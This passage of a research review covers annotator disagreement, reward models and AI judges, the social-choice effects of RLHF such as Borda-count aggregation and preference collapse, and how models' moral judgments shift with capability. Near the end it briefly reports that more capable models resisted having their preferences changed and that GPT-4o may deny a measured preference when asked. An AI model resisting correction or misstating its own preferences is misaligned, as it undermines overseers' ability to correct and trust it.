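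Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Few of the causes involve moral values. The main exception is refusals, as when one answer listed acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other said there were none. Sorting the disagreements by cause also required judgment, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

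Whether annotators disagree about a pair may also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers twice, once by rating each answer separately and once by comparing the two. Only about a quarter of the items that caused large disagreements in one format did so in the other. But each item had just two annotators, so chance alone would make the two sets of disputed items differ a good deal.

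### The same confidence on every pair

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one on majority labels and another on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it favoured in MultiPref's test pairs.

| Pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 0.786 | 0.669 |
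| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 |

Both versions favoured one answer about as firmly when people were divided as when they agreed. Results on HelpSteer2 were similar, although the models there were slightly less confident when people were divided.

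Training on all labels did remove one kind of overconfidence, which appears when the models are scored against individual annotators' labels. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3% of individual labels but had an average confidence of 76.2%, about 10 points too high. The model trained on all labels matched 64.8% and had an average confidence of 64.7%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also measures confidence against a label drawn at random from the annotators, because the usual measure assumes a single correct label.

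But the second model had learned how often people agree with its choices overall without learning which pairs divide people. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day can be right on average without knowing when it will rain.

Individual labels pull the prediction towards the true split just as soft labels do, so the gradient isn't the problem. But on a new pair, the model has to recognise from the text that people will disagree, which is difficult for several reasons. A Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can express disagreement only by bringing the two scores closer together. Yet the answers that divide people are often very different, such as a refusal and a detailed reply, and a model is likely to score them differently. Bradley–Terry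 training also ignores how strongly each annotator preferred an answer.

Four annotators are also too few to identify contested pairs reliably. If 20% of people would choose the less popular answer, four annotators will all agree 41% of the time, so many pairs in the "agree" row are probably more contested than they look.

A larger model might be better at spotting disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues tested two existing reward models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion. They treated a small difference between a pair's scores as a prediction that people would be divided, and used ROC AUC to measure how well this ranked strongly contested pairs above pairs on which people agree. Guessing gets 0.5. Skywork got 0.494 and Nemotron 0.400, compared with 0.458 for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for the one trained on all labels. Nemotron's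 result means that its score differences tended to be larger for the contested pairs than for the others. Different companies trained these models on different data, so this is not a clean test of size, but the results show no sign that size helps.

### Predicting a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. The distribution describes how much different people would like the answer. For a pair of answers, the model predicts how the difference between their scores varies from person to person. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference.

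Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of answer A. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, the model predicts that 50% of people will prefer A, 48% will call it a tie and only 2% will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it still predicts that 50% will prefer A, but 31% will prefer B, half of them strongly.

This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 higher than the ordinary model trained on majority labels, and was just as good at predicting which answer annotators would choose. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of people's ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 but lost about two points of accuracy. Both are improvements, but with an AUROC of 0.615, the model still misorders two such pairs nearly four times in ten.

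Part of the gain probably came from richer labels. The new model learned from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the ordinary model did not learn from. An older method that also predicts a mean and a variance, but learns only from which answer annotators preferred, had an AUROC of 0.549 and predicted annotators' choices barely better than chance.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the variances. If two answers have mean scores 0.36 apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, about 60% of people will prefer the first. If the gap and the standard deviations were ten times larger, the prediction would still be 60%. The same votes could therefore come from people who hardly care which answer they get or from people with strongly opposed tastes. The paper proposes collecting two more labels for each answer, recording whether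 it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. The shares of people who place an answer above each threshold are enough to work out its mean and standard deviation.

Fang and colleagues report that this method produced better reward models on four datasets. However, they took the threshold labels from other reward models and AI judges because existing datasets rarely contain them. The predicted spread may therefore not match the spread among people.

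Some of the spread in ratings comes from annotators using the scale differently, not from different opinions. One annotator might give two answers 2 and 4 out of 5 while a more generous one gives them 4 and 5, even though both prefer the second. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling such ratings yields a reward model for an average rater who matches no actual person, and proposes estimating how each annotator uses the scale.

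### Automated judges on contested comparisons

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on the same pairs, using a prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people's preferences diverged and 73.1% of those on which people agreed. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, it picked a winner 42.6% of the time, so it could recognise similar answers but not disagreement among annotators. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, compared with 64.6% of pairs on which people agreed. For diverging pairs with strong preferences on both sides, the rate was 65.0%.

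The judge's choices also favoured particular policies. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the answer that complied won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A chatbot that refuses doubtful requests or asks what the user means will therefore score lower for a policy that many people prefer. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive questions from general benchmarks. That would make the rankings fairer, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how chatbots handle those questions.

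A judge's instructions can determine whether scale appears to help. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers to each question and had AI judges grade the chosen answers on two benchmarks. Scores on Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, improved up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is asked only for the best answer "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter model reached its highest score after just 600,000 pairs.

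The best evidence on moral dilemmas comes from *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), which compared how five models answered divisive questions with how they judged other answers to them. One dilemma was whether to give a patient paraplegia to save four others from it. A model could call the question debatable when answering it, or declare a tie when judging a pair of short arguments, one for each side. On moral dilemmas, all five models were less neutral when judging pairs than when answering, by 34 to 69 percentage points.

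Size had no consistent effect. On moral dilemmas, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 34 points of neutrality, compared with 58 for the 8-billion version. But when the models judged debates between two other models, the larger one declared fewer ties over the whole benchmark, about 23% compared with 63%.

Radharapu and colleagues found that reasoning and presentation affect judges' choices, so a judge may pick the better argued response without favouring its conclusion. A judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly neutral, even with no information about how people are divided. Still, a developer who uses a judge that picks winners to train another model will teach that model to favour one side of many open questions, even if the judge gives balanced answers in conversation.

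### Seeing the same things and weighing them differently

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why judges disagree. It asked 21 language models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Two models were dropped because their choices depended too much on the order of the answers. When two of the other 19 picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that judged insightfulness consistently found the other more insightful.

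The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for any one judge but differed considerably between judges. Seven people who looked at 21 contested pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.8% of attributes but only 57.6% of overall choices. If most disagreement is about weights, identifying the attributes of answers more accurately won't remove it.

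Some attributes are exceptions to this average, however. When judges picked different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% about which had the correct final answer. Both attributes have a ground truth and are among those that matter most to the verdict. Better models could presumably settle many of these disagreements.

Larger models and weights fitted to each dataset both improved agreement with the labels in 17 datasets, some based on preferences and others on correct answers. Without adaptation, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters agreed with 63.8%, 66.7% and 70.8% of the labels. Cao and colleagues then kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights for each dataset. With 256 labels per dataset, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 67.8%, slightly better than the unadapted 9-billion-parameter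 model. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels.

A few hundred labels may be enough to teach a judge a particular group's priorities, once someone has decided which group to use. Preferences differ between the datasets, with the preferred answers tending to be longer in one and shorter in another.

Developers can also train a judge to report how people's preferences split instead of picking a winner. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what a person chose. Like the logarithmic loss, this score is lowest on average when the judge gives the true split. After this training, models with 7 and 9 billion parameters matched the distribution of human preferences better than with any prompting or calibration method in the comparison.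 The 9-billion-parameter model's mean squared error was still 0.076, or a typical miss of about 28 percentage points.

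## What averaging contested judgments does to the values a model learns

Annotators can disagree about which of two answers is better, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. Fitting that score merges everyone's judgments into a single ranking, under a rule that developers seldom choose deliberately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the rule is in effect a voting method called the Borda count.

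### How fitting a score counts votes

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It suits people who judge quality by the same standard and sometimes make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what happens when people apply different criteria that are missing from the model's data, such as their politics, income or reading of the instructions.

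An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof uses the gradient of the log loss, which for each pair is the predicted probability minus the actual share. At the best fit, these gradients sum to zero for each answer, so its predicted probabilities of being preferred to the other answers have the same total as the actual shares. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted probability against every other answer, so it has a higher total and therefore a higher Borda count.

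The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. Real reward models only approximate these conditions, so they only approximate the Borda count.

### The majority's favourite loses

Suppose that 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

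| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A is the first choice of 55% of people and beats each rival by 55 to 45. The fitted model still gives B the highest score, because everybody prefers B to C. It predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If C is removed, A scores higher than B, because the only comparison left is the one A wins by 55 to 45.

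C could just be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and its guarantee assumes that people split nearly evenly between nearly identical answers. That isn't true here, since everyone notices that C is worse.

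*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the choice of pairs also matters. If the developers never compared B with C, A would win. Reducing the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting the scores also changes the winner to A, and the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes this step as common practice. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none.

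Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would total 1.10, C 1.00 and B 0.90, so their favourite, A, would win.

### What scale does to the ranking

Collecting more comparisons makes the Borda winner more certain. With ten comparisons of each pair, chance would put A ahead of B about 13% of the time, and with a hundred, less than 0.1% of the time. But the extra data provide no reason to think B is the fairer choice, because they only make the estimates of the shares more accurate and don't change the rule for combining them.

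A larger model doesn't change the rule either. On the three pairs in the example, the entropy of people's choices averages 0.459 nats, which is the lowest possible loss for a model that can predict each pair separately. The best Bradley–Terry fit has a loss of 0.571, because no set of three scores can reproduce the three shares. The 0.112 difference comes from the form of the model, so neither more parameters nor more data will remove it.

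Size can help with a different problem. A model that can't score answers freely may rank two answers in the opposite order to the one everybody prefers. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof of this for reward models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, and mentions an extension to richer models. A larger model is freer to avoid such mistakes, but it also comes closer to the conditions under which its ranking is exactly the Borda ranking.

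### Strong and weak preferences

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most from high-income families. The high-income applicants slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

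*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker example. Suppose an option benefits 70% of people by 1 unit each and harms the other 30% by 10 units each, for an average loss of 2.3 units per person. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the 30% almost always vote against the option, while the 70% vote for it only 73% of the time because their preference is mild. The option still gets 51% of the votes, and so a positive score. Raising the harm to 1,000 units per person would leave the vote share and the score almost unchanged.

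Under some further assumptions, Aouad and colleagues show that the fit weights people by how unpredictable their choices are. Someone who chooses almost at random gets a weight of about 0.25, and someone who picks the same side 99% of the time gets about 0.01. Their formula implies that the influence of the most decided people levels off, because the weight shrinks only as fast as the preference grows, although they write that this influence vanishes in the limit.

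They propose training the model to predict the winner of each comparison instead of its probability. If people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice is also the best one on average. In simulations with AI personas based on real people, this method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But tastes in the 70/30 example aren't symmetric, and the method would pick the same harmful option.

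Giving strong preferences less weight is sometimes sensible. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and fanatics have very strong preferences. But the fit also gives less weight to the strong preferences of the student who needs a grant.

### From scores to behaviour

The next stage of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. As with the instruction-tuned models discussed earlier, an answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. If β is 0.1, it gives B 99.5% of the time and A, the first choice of 55% of people, about once in 200 answers.

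When there are only two possible answers and 51% of people prefer one, a model trained without any penalty does best by giving that answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference collapse, because the model almost entirely ignores what the minority wants.

They show that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the starting model already favours some answers, and this can outweigh a majority's preference. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers by 60 to 40, but the starting model favours the second by 90 to 10. With β at 1, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6, so it gives the first in only 14% of the cases where it gives either.

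To test this in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually put nearly all of a pair's combined probability on one answer, while the reward models were much less one-sided. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because longer answers are less probable simply for having more tokens, and many differently worded answers can express the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains some of the imbalance. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

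Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the trained model reproduces the reward model's probabilities. For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, it reduced the divergence between the two models from 2.23 to 1.57. Answers became more than twice as long, and perplexity (lower is better) rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The reported entropy of the answers fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to increase variety. Even if the method worked perfectly, the trained model would match the reward model rather than the public, and in the example above it would still favour B over A by 55% to 33%.

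### Aggregated labels in prompts

Majority labels can cause problems even when nobody trains a model on them. A user can put labelled examples in a prompt and ask the model to label new texts the same way. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models learn less from such examples when the labels combine several people's judgments. It uses two datasets, one about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and one about emotions.

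They first measured each model's prior assumptions by showing it 45 texts with randomly assigned labels, which carry no information about how the texts and labels are related. They then showed it the same texts with real labels, either from one annotator or aggregated over all of them. Among these sets of labels, the aggregate ranked on average at the 22nd percentile for how well models reproduced it on new texts. It ranked at the 39th percentile for improvement over the prior assumptions, even though it started low and so had more room to improve.

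This is probably because a majority label needn't follow any one person's rule. One annotator marked "authority" more readily than the others, even when a post mentioned only one authority figure. A model can learn that habit from examples. But if this annotator is in the majority on some posts and outvoted on others, the aggregated labels look inconsistent, and the model may treat them as noise and fall back on its prior assumptions.

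The model tended to perform better or improve more for annotators who often disagreed with the majority. Similarity to the aggregate correlated negatively with performance or improvement in 17 of 24 cases, though only six of these correlations were statistically significant. The study had just 11 annotators, and its results were less clear when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that aggregation explains only part of the gap between prompted models and a smaller model trained on the task. They cite earlier work in which larger models were especially likely to rely on their prior assumptions, which suggests that scale alone won't solve this.

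### Is there a better rule?

Social choice theory studies rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy four reasonable conditions: it must work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to a third, and not simply follow one person. The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why removing C changed the winner. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and one by Amartya Sen to training on human feedback. Sen's theorem implies that no rule that works for all preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee more than one person the final say over their own private matters.

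These theorems don't apply perfectly to training on feedback. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) analyses how such training differs from voting. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) note that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless answers and changes as developers collect feedback. They treat the theorems as a warning that no rule will have every desirable property.

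Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores for the three answers can match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become nearly certain as the pool of annotators grows. The proof must depend on further assumptions, because with three answers and every ranking equally likely, even a huge group produces a cycle only about 9% of the time.

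*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects alignment to a rule that can handle cycles. A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats by majority on average. In the cycle above, it gives each answer a third of the time. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, when people choose very decisively, the worst possible loss of average benefit is at least twice as large under the standard method as under this rule. But *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the population as a whole, not the groups within it. When one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so in the 55/45 example it always picks A, the last choice of 45% of people.

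Training a model to follow written principles, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, doesn't avoid the problem. An and Du describe this approach as a move from combining preferences to combining judgments, where consistency becomes a central concern. Suppose the rule is to remove comments that are insulting and also target a group. One moderator thinks a comment does both, another thinks it is only insulting, and a third thinks it only targets a group. Two of the three say it is insulting and two say it targets a group, but two would leave it up. A model trained on the majority's answer to each of these three questions would learn views that contradict the rule.

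### Keeping more than one score

Developers can keep some of the disagreement instead of looking for a better average. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

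| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both, judged by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both, judged by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging answers by the low end of the range, which penalises any answer that scores badly on one of the criteria. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. Judging by the low end also lowered accuracy by two percentage points compared with the ordinary model. This method makes sense when the objection is that an answer would help somebody build a weapon, but on a moral dilemma it would give a near-veto to whoever objects most, and the model would favour answers that offend nobody.

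Comparisons alone can't fix the width of a predicted range, but the two threshold labels that Fang and colleagues add to each answer can. Suppose the low threshold is 0 and the high one is 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, a bell curve must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first figure is only 60%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. However, developers have to pay for the extra labels, and a bell curve can't represent an answer that half of people love and half hate.

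*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward models. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, then models with 55% of the total weight should too. In the running example, two models are enough, one for each ranking. The number of models needn't grow with the population, since the preferences of 25 people drawn at random would match everyone's shares with an average squared error of at most 0.01. But nobody observes people's complete preferences, and finding a set of models that matches all the shares exactly is computationally intractable in general. The paper therefore adds models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. The resulting sets matched annotators' shares better than any single reward model could.

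The reward models may not correspond to any real people. If half the population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The same is true if half ranks B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though B is a natural compromise in the first population and A in the second. To separate types of annotator, developers have to collect more than one comparison from each person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that this requires rankings of three or more answers, but the survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions.

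They also have to decide how to use the finished set of reward models. They can show users several answers, merge them into one, let each user choose, or pick a reward model at random for each request. Random choice preserves variety in stories and images, but a moderator that worked this way would treat identical comments differently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree too much with the population. That protects users from extreme views, but a model that represents a small group with an unpopular moral view could look like an outlier too.

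Separate reward models for known groups are easier to explain. They would give A to the 55% and B to the 45%, so everyone would get their first choice. But small groups supply little data, and the studies of annotators' backgrounds found that group membership poorly predicts one person's judgments. Personalising for each individual can reinforce what users already believe. Neither approach helps when one decision has to apply to everybody.

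### In defence of averaging

A deployed model has to respond somehow, and if it must give everyone the same answer, someone will be dissatisfied. There is a good case for B, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count in their survey as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics say this rewards blandness, but on a question such as how to discuss abortion with a stranger, a bland answer may be what most people would accept.

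Averaging people's benefits also has a respectable justification, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that derives a form of averaging from assumptions about rational choice. Aouad and colleagues appeal to this theorem. But comparisons don't measure how much each person benefits, and people who favour compromise can disagree about what to average. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would pick the first, and one comparison per person can't show which answer that is.

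An and Du object that developers often adopt the Borda count without meaning to; they don't conclude that the rule itself is bad. A legislature that uses a voting rule has at least chosen it, and its members can argue for another. Developers could likewise publish their rule, explain how they picked the answers to compare, and report which answers would have won under other rules. Current practice falls short of this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

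Openness would let people contest the rule, but they might not agree on a replacement, since people have a reason to favour the Copeland rule if they expect to be in the majority and Borda's if they expect to be in the minority. An and Du list a version of this among the field's open problems, asking how a divided society should choose and update the principles its AI systems follow.

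## How moral judgments change as models become more capable

Models' moral judgments change from one generation to the next. Takemoto found that larger models make choices closer to people's in the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas, but on a different test, more capable models' judgments have moved further from people's.

### Less concerned with loyalty

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong 116 briefly described behaviours were, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). In 2015, Clifford and colleagues had put the same descriptions to a sample of Americans that Kirgis describes as nationally representative. Most of the behaviours violate one of six "moral foundations", the basic concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others use to explain moral disagreement. A boy who laughs at an amputee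 violates care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. A girl who takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders, violates authority. The other three are fairness, liberty and sanctity.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty.

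To compare the models, Kirgis used principal component analysis, which compresses each model's ratings into a few numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. On a plot of two of these numbers, the newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average. Smaller and older models were closer, as were the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

The evidence that capability drives this is weak. Kirgis judged the trend from the plot, without a statistical test, and included only two to six models from each company. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, and among the other companies' models, the more capable ones also tend to be newer. Models from the same company cluster together, which is consistent with an effect of post-training, but Kirgis could not test where in training the differences arise. One explanation Kirgis suggests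 is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

Moving away from an average can also mean moving towards one group. American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to the other moral foundations, while conservatives weigh all of them more evenly. Kirgis describes the models' pattern as a liberal slant.

### Why the two tests might disagree

The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different values. None of the Moral Machine's nine factors concerns loyalty or sanctity. A model's answers could come to match people's preference for saving more lives while giving less weight than people do to an employee's loyalty.

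The format also matters, because a severity scale can show that a model judges everything more harshly than people do, which a choice between two outcomes cannot. But uniform harshness wouldn't explain Kirgis's result, because the models were harsher than people on some foundations and more lenient on others.

The human samples also differ, with volunteers from around the world in one test and Americans in the other, though this probably explains little. If the volunteers cared less about authority than the American public, a model that stopped giving weight to authority could move closer to the volunteers and further from the Americans, but the driving dilemmas hardly involve authority.

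The range of models may matter more. Takemoto included models with less than a billion parameters, and some of the improvement with size probably came from understanding the dilemmas correctly. Kirgis's models could presumably all understand a one-sentence description. Perhaps models move closer to people's judgments while they are learning to understand the questions, then move away as post-training gives them their own character. GPT-4's unusually firm preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas would fit this explanation. Checking it would require giving both tests to the same models, ideally before and after post-training, which neither study did.

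The studies of separate countries don't support either trend. Dao-Sy and colleagues found no effect of size, and Ziems and colleagues found that general ability helped far more with some populations than with others. Whether a more capable model's moral judgments are closer to people's seems to depend a good deal on the population.

### More coherent and more alike

Models can also be compared with each other instead of with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then tested whether a single ranking could account for each model's choices. Their formula assumes that a model's liking for an outcome varies around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ:

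P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random between the options in each pair, 25% of triples would form cycles, compared with less than 1% for the largest models.

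Some of this could again reflect better reading comprehension, because a model that doesn't understand the options, or that favours whichever comes first, will look incoherent. Coherence also doesn't make values good, since someone who always prefers the outcome with the most money is coherent.

As models' scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge) rose, their preferences became more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train on overlapping text. Similar post-training could have the same effect. Kirgis found consistent differences between companies, which is compatible with this convergence because capable models can differ systematically and still be much more alike than weak ones. If the convergence continues, people who consult a different company's model on a contested question will get less of a second opinion.

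The preferences that models share aren't always ones that people would endorse. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The calculation assumes that the value of saving N people is a × ln N + b, where a measures how much numbers matter to the model and b how much it favours the country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

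N_US/N_Japan = e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a)

Halving *a* would raise the ratio from 10 to 100 even if the preference for Japan stayed the same. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong national bias, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on numbers.

Other trends with size were mixed. More capable models were more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, but less willing to have their own preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues could still change the preferences a model had developed by default by training it to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new questions, but the method requires someone to choose the assembly.

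### Grading the argument instead of the verdict

A more capable model might argue for its moral verdicts more carefully, even if people never agree on the verdicts themselves. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas, some in which a person asks for advice and some in which an AI has to act. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy, 64% of them with doctorates, wrote a list of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. A criterion might require an answer to mention that a particular person would be harmed, or to explain how it weighs two conflicting duties. They also gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid.

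One specialist wrote each list of criteria, and a second could edit or add to it. When two experts separately judged whether answers met the criteria, their agreement was high (kappa of 0.75). The criteria are therefore clear enough to apply, but two philosophers working independently might not have written the same ones. More than four in five of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. For this reason, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also titled *MoReBench*, suggest comparing models across more cultures.

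The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received nearly the same average score (0.53 and 0.55). Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but this is still an advance on benchmarks that count a minority verdict as an error.

The main results come from using another model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade the reasoning that models wrote before answering. On average, 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. In a dilemma about a chess tutor, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned the students' over-reliance on the program but didn't connect it with their coming tournament. The harm criteria may be easier to meet, since an answer can avoid recommending anything harmful by making no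 recommendation.

Larger models had no clear advantage at weighing considerations:

| Model family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5% | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.9% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude 4 | 43.3% | – | 51.1% |
| gpt-oss | 47.0% | – | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 | 65.1% | – | 64.7% |

On the overall score, the largest model didn't come first in any of the five families. But longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models often write more. The researchers therefore also calculated a score per 1,000 characters, using the average length of the reasoning. On this second score, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini.

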